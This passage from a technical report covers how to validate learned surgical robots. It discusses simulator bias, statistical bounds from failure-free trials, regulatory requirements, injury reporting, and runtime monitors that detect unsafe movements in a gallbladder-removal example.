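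Almost all the uncertainty comes from the five organs on which the real and simulated results differ. Four had failures only in the real trials, and one had a failure only in simulation. The variance of the differences is $0.05-0.03^2=0.0491$. Over 100 trials, this gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 9.3%. The real trials alone would have given an estimate of 6%, with an interval of 1.3% to 10.7%. Adding 10,000 simulated runs therefore improves precision only as much as adding about 14% more real trials.

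Both intervals rely on a normal approximation, which is rough with so few failures. An exact interval for 6 failures in 100 trials runs from 2.2% to 12.6%. Badithela and colleagues use a method that is valid for any number of trials.

The method was tested on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them down, with 60 paired cases at a time. Each attempt was scored from 0 to 1. When simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, the method saved just over 25% of the physical trials, and at 0.59 it saved just over 20%. In a third set-up, where the correlation was about −0.05, it saved none. Adding simulated runs soon stopped helping in all three set-ups, because the number of paired trials limits how precisely the simulator's bias can be estimated. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) later used the same estimator for fine manipulation, with simulated scenes rebuilt from real ones.

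Let $p_Y$ be the real failure rate, $p_f$ the simulated one and $p_{Yf}$ the share of cases that fail both in reality and in simulation. When failures are uncommon, the variance of the differences is about $p_Y+p_f-2p_{Yf}$, compared with about $p_Y$ without the simulator. The correction therefore helps only if $p_{Yf}>p_f/2$, which means that more than half of the simulated failures must also happen on the real robot. In the example, two of three did. Many simulators may not meet this condition, since *MANIGUARD* found only a weak link between simulated and physical safety violations.

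The corrected rate also applies only to the population the paired cases came from. Trials on healthy pig organs correct the estimate only for such organs, and the simulator's bias may be quite different for an inflamed human gallbladder.

If failures are so rare that the paired trials contain none, the method cannot estimate how often the simulator misses them. Suppose the simulated failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and 100 paired trials succeed both in simulation and in reality. Every difference is zero, so the formula makes no correction, and the normal approximation implies that the bias is known exactly. But 100 such trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the simulator misses a real failure in fewer than 3% of cases. The real failure rate could be 3,000 times the simulated one. Reducing the possible error to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 paired trials.

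### Small errors, large effects on rare failures

In an earlier example, the hook burned the duct whenever a normally distributed position error exceeded 4.265 standard deviations, which happened once in 100,000 operations. Suppose the simulator uses a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, but the true value is 1.2 millimetres. The limit of 4.265 millimetres is then only 3.55 true standard deviations, and the true failure rate is 19 in 100,000. Importance sampling in the simulator would still return 1 in 100,000, with a small reported uncertainty.

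The simulator's mistake would be hard to notice in ordinary runs. The median error is 0.67 millimetres in the simulator and 0.81 millimetres in reality, a difference nobody would see by watching. The mistake has a modest effect on common failures.

| Simulated failure rate | Real failure rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 2.6% | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.50% | 5.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.097% | 9.7 |
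| 0.001% | 0.019% | 19 |

A tester who confirms that the simulator predicts a 5% failure rate to within a factor of two has therefore learned little about how accurately it predicts an event 5,000 times as rare.

A simulator can underestimate the failure rate even when its spread of errors is almost exactly right. Suppose the camera's calibration slips in one operation in a thousand, and errors in those operations have a standard deviation of 5 millimetres. The standard deviation over all operations rises only from 1 to 1.01 millimetres, but the failure rate rises to 21 in 100,000. A team that measured 100 operations would have a 90% chance of seeing no slipped calibration.

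### Varying the settings

Developers who do not know the true stiffness or friction can vary it from run to run, which is called domain randomisation. It is mainly a training method, meant to produce policies that work across the whole range. Shahid and colleagues consider it the most reliable way to move a policy from simulation to a robot, and cite success rates of 90–97.5% in cutting rope and suture thread. Those rates are higher than the 50% for pulling tissue aside, but this is weak evidence that domain randomisation helps, because the tasks differ. Scheikl and colleagues tried domain randomisation on their own task and saw no noticeable benefit in initial tests.

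A tester can also use the simulator to find out how much a result depends on an uncertain setting. If the standard deviation of the position error could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 millimetres, the failure rate in the example could range from about 1 in 20 million to 1 in 5,300. This range reflects the uncertainty in that setting, but it is too wide for a decision and still ignores anything missing from the simulator, such as heat.

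### Bounding the gap from measurements

Measurements can replace a guessed range. Suppose a team records the position error in 100 physical runs and finds a standard deviation of 1.2 millimetres. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 1.05 to 1.39 millimetres, which corresponds to failure rates between about 3 and 111 in 100,000. The team can use the upper end as a cautious estimate.

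This bound is narrow because it assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. When calibrations slip, they do not, and the bound could be falsely reassuring. A bound without this assumption has to rely on counting failures, and 100 trials without a missed failure again cannot rule out a missed-failure rate of up to 3%. That bound is safe, but too wide to be useful for rare injuries.

### Credibility standards

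In 2018, the engineering society ASME published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much evidence a simulation of a medical device needs. The team using the simulation first defines the question and the context of use, which is the simulation's role in answering it. The team then rates the model risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the simulation and how serious a wrong decision would be. Higher risk calls for stronger evidence that the program solves its equations correctly, that its results match experiments, and that those experiments are relevant to the intended use.

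For the gallbladder robot, relying on a heat simulation carries little risk if engineers use it only to choose which policies to try on bench organs, but a high risk if it is the main evidence that the robot burns fewer than 1 duct in 10,000.

The FDA's 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, takes a similar approach. It accepts evidence such as comparisons with bench tests, living subjects and population data. It covers models built on physical laws and excludes purely data-driven ones, so it would apply to a finite-element model of heat but not to Cosmos-Surg-dVRK. For learned simulators, *Physical AI* recommends using paired real trials to check scores, rankings and types of failure, and checking again whenever the simulator changes.

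Both V&V 40 and the guidance require a team to justify extrapolating from the conditions it tested to those it wants to predict, but neither sets a number of trials or an acceptable error. If the tests covered ordinary operations and the prediction concerns a one-in-100,000 event, the justification has to come from physics and engineering judgement, because there are no data on the event itself.

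### Events that nobody has observed

Validating a simulator means comparing its predictions with observations, so none of these remedies can validate it for an event that has never occurred. A team can, however, validate the steps that would lead to the event. Suppose smoke hides the duct in 1 operation in 50, the position estimate drifts by more than 4 millimetres in 1 in 200 of those episodes, and the robot fails to stop in 1 in 10 of the episodes with drift. The whole sequence then happens once in 100,000 operations. Observing it 20 times would take about two million operations, but observing each step 20 times would take about 1,000, 4,000 and 200 trials respectively.

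The team could get the first figure from recordings of ordinary surgery and stage the other two steps on bench tissue, with real smoke and a deliberately shifted position estimate. Each step has to start from conditions that the previous one actually produces, because a robot might stop reliably after a sudden shift but not after a slow drift in smoke. The calculation covers only this route to a burn, while the true rate also includes routes that nobody has thought of.

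## Physical trials and what regulators ask for

Bench tests with real smoke are one of several kinds of physical trial a surgical robot can go through before it treats patients. Teams usually start with artificial tissue, then move on to organs and live animals. Some also use human cadavers before operating on people with a surgeon standing by. Each stage adds something the others lack, so each can expose different errors in a learned reward or constraint.

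### From artificial tissue to the first patients

| Stage | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial tissue | A reward that favours jerky or forceful movements; a boundary in the wrong place | Burns; scores that depend on how real tissue looks |
| Ex vivo organs | A reward that ignores heat; a constraint with no limit on power or time | Anything that involves bleeding, breathing or healing |
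| Live animals | A reward that favours too much heat when tissue bleeds; leaks in the following days | Errors specific to human anatomy and disease |
| Human cadavers | A constraint that fails on unusual human ducts or old scars | Anything that involves bleeding, breathing or healing |
| First patients, under supervision | Errors that need living human tissue | Rare errors, and errors the surgeon stops in time |

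Artificial tissue is cheap, and a team can mould a duct in any position it wants to test. But success on artificial tissue may predict little about real tissue. Chen and colleagues trained a policy for a needle task that succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on a suture pad and 1 of 20 on pig liver and gallbladder. Doubling the training data from the same source raised the pad score to 19 and lowered the pig tissue score to 0. When the doubled amount of data came from two sources instead, the policy scored 17 on the pad and 10 on pig tissue. These policies have no reward, but a reward that scores camera images could fail in the same way.

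Ex vivo organs are real tissue, so temperature sensors in them can reveal the deep burns and the missing time limit of the gallbladder example. The team has to warm the organ to body temperature first. Suppose the hook heats the duct by 15 °C and holds it there for ten seconds. A duct at a room temperature of 20 °C reaches only 35 °C, which does no damage. In the body, it would start at 37 °C and reach 52 °C, and ten seconds at 52 °C are equivalent to 85 minutes at 43 °C. Even with a warmed organ, the result is approximate, because there is no flowing blood to carry some of the heat away.

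*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes operations that surgeons performed on two live pigs using humanoid robots. The pigs' breathing and a slight drift of the robots' bases kept moving the points around which the instruments pivot. A constraint that stores the duct's position as fixed coordinates could work perfectly on a bench but fail in these conditions. However, laboratory animals are mostly young and healthy, so they are a poor test of a reward that wrongly scores scar tissue as the correct layer.

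Supervision protects the first patients, but it also hides errors. If the surgeon takes over, nobody learns whether the robot would have caused an injury, so a cautious team counts every safety takeover as a failure. The surgeon may also be too slow. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, lists among the risks of autonomy that the machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. A hook moving at 50 millimetres per second would cross the 3-millimetre margin in the gallbladder example in 0.06 seconds, faster than anyone can react.

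### A learned policy in live rabbits

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) may have run the most advanced trial of a learned cutting policy so far, reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded how the surgeon removed the appendix from rabbits. They then trained a policy by imitation to do the same with two robot arms, and tested it in three stages.

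1. In a simulator, they compared 31 designs, with 16 attempts each, and chose the one that most often got its instruments into position without pushing dangerously hard.
2. They ran this design on a rabbit cadaver for 15 sessions, about 18 minutes in all. The instruments never strained the entry points. But the software that recognises the current step of the operation jumped to the final step within about 10 seconds.
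3. They retrained the policy on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits and used it on four others, with the electric current on. The surgeon chose the step by pressing a key.

The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, one robot arm started in an awkward position, and a safety program stopped it before the policy could act. All four animals survived the week of observation without visible abnormalities.

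The step-recognition fault shows why the physical stages are worth the effort. In live rabbits, the step-recognition software agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of the policy's decisions, so a robot that relied on it could have started cutting far too early. With the same fault, a system that has a separate reward for each step would apply the wrong reward.

The trial provides much less evidence about burns. The surgeon rehearsed the cut without current and switched it on only for the last demonstration in each animal, so at most four of the 849 demonstrations show what heat does to tissue. The team reports that the jaws were closed whenever the policy applied the current, and that the instruments stayed within 0.84 millimetres of their pivot points. Neither measurement would reveal a burn to neighbouring tissue. A week is long enough for many leaks to appear, but too short to reveal a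 scar that slowly narrows a duct.

### Running the software silently beside a surgeon

A team can also test the robot's software during real operations by having it receive the live pictures and compute the movement it would make, without carrying it out, while the surgeon operates as usual. The FDA calls this "shadow deployment". According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an August 2026 FDA discussion paper lists it among the ways to confirm that a device works in practice.

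Silent running is a good test of a learned constraint. Like replaying old recordings, it can measure how often the constraint would block safe movements, and with enough patients it also covers real injuries. If surgeons injure the duct in 0.3% of operations, 10,000 silent operations will include about 30 injuries. For each injury, the tester can check whether the constraint would have blocked the harmful movement, and whether the learned reward scores that part of the operation lower than comparable harmless parts. Both checks require following up the patients.

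A silent test is a much weaker test of the policy, because the robot's own actions never change the scene. Suppose the policy makes ten decisions a second, and each would move the hook 0.1 millimetres closer to the duct than the surgeon does. In a silent test, the surgeon's movement determines the next image, so the difference stays at 0.1 millimetres and looks harmless. If the robot were in control, the errors would add up to 1 millimetre per second and use up the 3-millimetre margin in three seconds. A policy that would linger over the liver would also never receive images of the dry, burned surface that its reward scores highly.

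Yee and colleagues made two comparisons in which the policy that agreed best with surgeons' recordings was the worse choice. In one, they trained five versions of a policy that differed in how much of the image-processing network the training could adjust. From the least to the most adjustable version, the average error against held-out recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated attempts with dangerous pushing rose from 6% to 69%. In the other, a policy trained on badly synchronised recordings had an error of 0.138, compared with 0.148 for the alternative, but it lifted the appendix safely in 19% of attempts, compared with 81%.

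### Counting trials without a failure

Physical trials avoid that problem, but there are few of them. Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is good above about 30 trials.

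| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Kim and colleagues report that SRT-H (second row) succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. Counting the tasks separately does not lower this bound. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* describes 17 tasks per organ, which makes 136 successes and an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate per task. But an operation includes all 17 tasks, and a 2.2% failure rate in each gives a 31% failure rate for the operation. This calculation also assumes that tasks on the same organ are independent, which they are not.

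The bound covers only the failures that the trial could detect and the kind of organ it used, so it does not apply to bile leaks or to inflamed human gallbladders.

Surgeons' results set the standard for comparison. *Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Pucher et al., 2018) pooled studies of about 505,000 patients and put the rate of bile duct injury in keyhole gallbladder removal at 0.32–0.52%. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata et al., 2023) studied about a million older Americans and counted only injuries that needed surgical reconstruction within a year. The rate was 0.2% after ordinary keyhole surgery and 0.7% after surgery with a surgeon-controlled robot. The patients were not randomly assigned, so the robot may not explain the whole difference.

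Showing that a robot's duct injury rate is below 0.3% takes about 1,000 operations without an injury. A robot that only just meets the standard will almost certainly fail this test. A robot needs a true rate of about 1 in 9,500 to have a 90% chance of passing. A plan that allows one injury needs about 1,580 operations. Showing that a robot is better than surgeons takes far more, because a randomised trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.3% to 0.15% needs about 15,600 patients in each group.

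An average failure rate can also hide a higher rate in a small group of patients. If 2% of patients have an unusually placed duct, 1,000 operations will include about 20 of them. Even if none of those 20 operations fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for that group is 14%.

### Why a software change restarts the count

The formula applies only if every trial tests the same policy. Retraining a neural network can change its movements in any situation, including those the old version handled safely. Even if the old version succeeded 1,000 times, those successes don't count as trials of the new one, so the formula puts no limit on the new version's failure rate. A team that retrains after every 200 operations can never show that any version's failure rate is below 1.5%.

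In the rabbit trials, for example, Yee and colleagues trained the live-animal policy from scratch and replaced the cutting instrument. The clean record on cadavers therefore supports the design and the robot's mechanics, but the cadaver trials don't count as trials of the policy that operated on live animals.

Some changes need not restart the count of trials. If engineers change the colour of a button and can show that the policy's outputs stay identical, the earlier trials still apply. A change to the learned reward affects patients only through retraining, but retraining produces a new policy, which needs new trials. Loosening a learned constraint can matter even without retraining, since the policy may start to make movements that the old constraint blocked.

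### Failure rates too low to test

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued against relying on tests to show that failure rates are very low. They discussed aircraft software that had to fail less than once in a billion hours, which would take one aircraft about 114,000 years to test. They also showed that for someone who starts out knowing almost nothing about the failure rate, a long run without failures gives only about an even chance of another run as long. They doubted that good engineering practice, mathematical proof or backup software could supply the missing evidence.

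Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human driving in the United States led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

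Surgeons injure the bile duct far more often than aircraft software fails, so a trial of 1,000 operations could test whether a robot's average injury rate is acceptable. But that trial would be too small to detect a fault in the reward that burns the duct in 1 operation in 100,000. Detecting that fault would require 300,000 operations, which would take ten robots 30 years at four operations a day, 250 days a year, and nobody could change the software during that time. Patients in the trial would also be at risk of this injury.

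### Counting earlier evidence

One reply to this argument is that a team already has evidence from bench tests, proofs and simulations, and if this justifies some confidence in the robot, fewer trials may be enough. But ordinary Bayesian statistics needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so much detail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) addressed this problem with an approach that became known as conservative Bayesian inference. The team states only the beliefs it can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with them.

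Suppose the team is confident, with probability $\theta$, that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$. It wants to show that the rate is at most a less demanding limit $b$. The worst case that fits this belief puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and everything else just above $b$. After $n$ trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most $b$ is therefore at least

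$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

For the gallbladder robot, let $\epsilon$ be 1 in 10,000 and $b$ be 0.3%.

| Earlier confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Trials without a failure needed for 95% confidence in 0.3% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,014 |
| 80% | 537 |
| 90% | 258 |

The simple bound needs 998 trials, so a confidence of 50% saves nothing, whereas 90% saves about three quarters of the trials.

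The calculation still assumes independent trials on representative patients, a policy that does not change, and a justified level of initial confidence. If the team's 90% came from a simulator that did not model heat, and 50% would have been fair, 258 successes raise confidence to only 68%. An error in the learned reward could easily cause this overconfidence, because the team's confidence comes from the same simulator that missed the error.

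A single failure also reduces the method's guaranteed confidence to zero. The worst case puts the probability $\theta$ on a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out, and all the remaining probability is above $b$. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, and added the assumption that the failure rate cannot be below some small value. This keeps the confidence from falling to zero, but the added assumption must also be justified.

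### American rules

The United States has no specific guidance for autonomous surgical robots. In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of robotically assisted surgical devices should submit before selling them. The 50-page draft covers topics such as delays, control of instrument position, software, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on the subject, according to an article by the insurer Medmarc (2026, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*). The draft applies to robots that a surgeon operates from the same room. It excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon controls from elsewhere, although the FDA states that some recommendations may be relevant to them.

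The FDA discussed these excluded robots at a public workshop on December 2 and 3, 2026, but the workshop set no requirements. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) describes the workshop's purpose as gathering the views of manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others. The programme included terminology, technical questions and future policy. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems so far.

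RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups commenting on the draft want the agency to limit its cybersecurity requirements and address questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, asked on November 23 for less prescriptive, more risk-based guidance, according to Targeted News Service. When testing learned robots, a simulator can replace an animal study of instrument positions more safely than one of burns, because few surgical simulators compute heat.

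Until specific guidance exists, manufacturers of autonomous robots have to use the general regulatory routes for medical devices. Most surgical robots are in the middle risk class, and their manufacturers usually show that a new robot is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Agler warns that adding autonomy may move a device to the highest class. The manufacturer would then need premarket approval, which requires demonstrating safety and effectiveness directly. Agler lists bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, tests with users and validation of the algorithm among the possible ways to reduce the added risks.

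The FDA's August discussion paper concerns generative AI, so it could matter for robots built on large vision-language models. Under the approach it describes, a function would need more evidence if it acts more independently or can do more serious harm, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A robot that cuts on its own would rank near the top on both measures. The paper is not binding and proposes no policy change.

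Arnold & Porter note that the FDA asks in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This would let manufacturers sell devices despite the limits of testing, but it would put the first patients at greater risk. If a robot injures the duct in 1% of operations, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 will include no injury, and leaks or scars that appear late would delay the warning further.

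The paper also discusses how to control software changes. One option is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan in advance. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but it still needs as much statistical evidence. A plan for retraining a cutting policy would therefore need to include enough new trials to provide that evidence.

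A separate FDA draft on AI in device software received 48 submissions before comments closed in April 2025. In *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*, Medmarc expected a final version no earlier than late 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI and surgical robots are both among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

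### Risk management and European law

Manufacturers in the United States and Europe use ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks, checks that the measures work, and keeps collecting information after the device is on sale. Under the standard, the manufacturer decides which risks are acceptable.

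For the gallbladder robot, the hazard is heat, and the hazardous situation is a hot hook staying close to the duct for too long. If this happens in 1 operation in 5,000 and injures the duct half the time, the risk of injury is 1 in 10,000 operations. The standard ranks safe design first, protective measures second and warnings last, so a less powerful hook would be better than an alarm.

Nobody can measure the first of those two probabilities well for a rare software fault. IEC 62304, the companion standard for medical software, requires manufacturers to rate how dangerous their software is on the assumption that it will fail. That assumption favours protection outside the learned software, such as a circuit that cuts the current after a few seconds.

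The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires manufacturers to manage risk, verify and validate their software, and provide clinical evidence. An independent organisation called a notified body checks this work for all but the lowest-risk devices.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that require third-party assessment. Manufacturers must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate and robust. The data requirement could expose one cause of bad constraints, since recordings that leave out patients with unusual ducts are probably not representative.

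These duties do not yet apply to surgical robots. Under the Act as passed, they start in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

### Whether anyone has to check the reward

None of these rules explicitly requires a test of a learned reward. Regulators mainly evaluate the finished device, which may not contain the reward, because developers use the reward in training and can leave it out of the robot they sell. A manufacturer could submit excellent trial results for a policy without showing that the reward used to train it penalises burns.

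The AI Act comes closest, because its rules on technical documentation require a description of what the system is designed to optimise for. A manufacturer of the gallbladder robot would have to disclose that the reward came from surgeons' comparisons of videos, and an alert reviewer might then ask about heat. But describing a reward is much easier than showing that it is right, and the Act does not specify a test of the reward, such as training strong policies against it.

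Regulatory requirements are somewhat better at catching errors in learned constraints. If a manufacturer lists the 3-millimetre limit as a measure that reduces the risk of burns, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify that the limit is effective. A thorough check would include holding the hot hook just outside the limit to see whether it burns tissue, while a superficial one would confirm only that the robot never comes closer than 3 millimetres. How thorough the check is depends on the manufacturer and the reviewer.

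A reasonable argument for this approach is that patients are harmed by what a robot does, and a rule about rewards would not apply to a robot like SRT-H, which has none. The counterargument is that there are too few trials to reveal rare faults, while checking the reward can reveal some of them using few resources. Regulators already inspect how manufacturers develop software for much the same reason.

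### What injury reports reveal

Once a device is in use, reports of injuries are another source of evidence. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) covers 10,624 reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions.

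| Reported problem | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient | 14.7% |
| Electric sparks from an instrument | 10.5% |
| Instruments moved or acted unintentionally | 8.6% |
| System errors | 5.0% |
| Problems with video or images | 2.6% |

Surgeons controlled these robots, so the figures don't cover learned rewards. Most of the faults that people noticed and reported were visible and mechanical.

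In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows surgeons where their instruments are. In about three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to the injuries. The reports are not enough to establish whether the AI caused the increase, which could also reflect wider use or more diligent reporting.

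Adverse event reports rarely identify a software cause. Hospitals and manufacturers often write them from a short account of the operation, without the software's logs or the device itself. A surgeon who sees a bleeding artery may not know whether the navigation display was a few millimetres off at the time. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the database of reports alone, because many injuries go unreported and the database does not record how often people used the device.

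A faulty reward would be even harder to identify, because the robot would not malfunction in the usual sense. Suppose the gallbladder robot burns the duct from 3.1 millimetres away, and the patient returns with a leak a week later. The robot showed no error message, obeyed its constraint and earned a high reward. The hospital would probably record the leak as a known complication of gallbladder surgery and might not file a report. The endoscope video would show a clean, dry operation, so to find the cause an investigator would also need the software version, the position of the hook, a record of when the current was on and an estimate of the heat at the duct.

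## Catching an error during the operation

During an operation, a monitor uses the same kinds of information that an investigator would later read in the robot's logs to explain an injury such as a burn. To prevent the injury, the monitor has to detect that something is going wrong, select a response, and get the robot or the surgeon to carry it out before the tissue is permanently damaged.

### The time budget

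The monitor is in time if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{compute}}+t_{\text{respond}}<t_{\text{injury}},$$

where $t_{\text{injury}}$ runs from the start of the fault to the last moment at which a response still prevents the harm. Computing takes almost none of this time. The monitor in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* needs 2–3 milliseconds per decision. Detection often takes about a second, and a human response takes longer.

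In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) used a da Vinci console to control a simulated self-driving car. Fifteen drivers typed a text message with their heads outside the console until an alarm sounded, 3 seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. They first moved the controls an average of 2.7 seconds after the alarm in runs without a collision and 2.8 seconds after it in runs with one. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives a similar average of 2.72 seconds for drivers, but the two cars in its road tests warned the driver only about half a second before leaving the lane.

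Taking over a robot arm can be slower. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an experienced operator took 3–10 seconds to gain manual control of an industrial robot after stopping it. None of these people were surgeons, and a surgeon who is already watching the hook would probably react faster than someone who is texting.

The time to injury depends on the fault. Suppose the gallbladder robot's hook warms the bile duct from 37 °C by 2 °C a second, the duct cools by 1 °C a second once the current stops, and a dose of 60 equivalent minutes at 43 °C destroys it. If the current stops when the duct reaches temperature $T$, the total dose is about

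$$\frac{2^{T-43}}{60\ln 2}\left(\frac12+\frac11\right).$$

The first fraction in the brackets accounts for the heating and the second for the cooling. The total reaches 60 minutes if the current stops at 53.7 °C, about 8.3 seconds after the heating begins. The duct has received 20 of those minutes by then and receives the other 40 while it cools. A monitor that cut the current only when the measured dose reached 60 minutes would let the total reach 180.

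The table assumes that detection takes 1 second and the surgeon another 2.8.

| Fault | Time available | Automatic stop | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duct warms by 2 °C a second | 8.3 s | In time | In time |
| Duct warms by 5 °C a second | 3.4 s | In time | Too late |
| Hook starts 3 mm from the duct and moves towards it at 50 mm a second | 0.06 s | Too late | Too late |

For the last fault, the only protection is a filter that checks each movement before the robot makes it.

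### The surgeon as supervisor

Levendovics and colleagues found no significant correlation between drivers' takeover time and collisions. But in the last two of their four scenarios, drivers who understood their surroundings better had fewer collisions. Practice improved this understanding but did not shorten takeover time.

A surgical console makes it harder to keep track of the whole operation. According to *Should Robot-Assisted Surgery Tolerate or Even Accommodate Less Surgical Dexterity* (2023), surgeons must take their heads out of the console to check the patient's blood pressure and other vital signs, and assistants at the bedside often become disengaged during long operations. Experience with the robot may also delay a response. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people who knew a robot's behaviour gave it more time to solve a problem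 before stepping in. That patience is reasonable when a robot is stuck near a wall, but when a hot hook is near a duct, it uses up the time available to prevent an injury.

The wording of the alarm matters too. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) reviews driving studies in which giving an explanation with the request to take over delayed the driver's response. Drivers preferred to hear the explanation 30 seconds before the critical moment and the request 15 seconds before it. A surgical monitor will rarely have that much warning, so its alarm should probably give one short instruction and leave the explanation for later.

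### Limits for each step of the operation

The simplest monitors check whether the instruments stay within their usual range. A range for the whole operation would be too wide, because an open grasper is normal when the robot reaches for tissue and dangerous when it is holding some. Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh therefore learned separate limits for each step in *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*:

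1. Five people without surgical experience used a research robot to move a block, which stood in for dead tissue. They recorded ten runs without faults.
2. A program divided the task into six steps, using the positions of the robot's joints.
3. For each step, it stored the highest and lowest instrument position and grasper angle in the recordings.
4. During a new run, the monitor recognises the current step and raises an alarm when a value leaves that step's range.

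The team then injected faults and used video to establish which runs really failed.

| Fault and limits | Failures caught | False alarms in harmless runs | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped block, exact limits | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 | 14.4 s |
| Dropped block, wider limits | 6 of 6 | 1 of 10 | 11.4 s |
| Sudden jump, exact limits | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1.7 s |
| Sudden jump, wider limits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | None |

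Widening the limits by one standard deviation on each side hardly affected the monitor's performance on dropped blocks but made it useless for jumps, so a single margin may not suit every fault.

Yasar and Alemzadeh later replaced the fixed limits with neural networks. One network recognises the surgeon's current gesture, such as pushing a needle through tissue, and a second, trained on that gesture, classifies the movement as normal or an error. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. Accounting for the gesture raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.76 for suturing and from 0.73 to 0.88 for moving a simulated block.

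The monitor's alarms also came late, on average 57 milliseconds after the error for suturing and 1.7 seconds after it for the block task. The paper's abstract calls these figures reaction times, which could be mistaken for advance warning. The monitor flagged only 44% of the suturing errors and 28% of the block errors before they occurred. When the surgeon was pushing the needle through tissue, its alarms were 2.6 seconds late on average.

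Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, improved accuracy by comparing each new movement with recordings of normal ones and combining the results by vote. With recordings from two tasks combined, the method achieved an F1 score of 0.94–0.95, compared with 0.86–0.87 for ordinary networks. It had no clear advantage with the smaller set of recordings from a single task.

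### Disagreement among several policies

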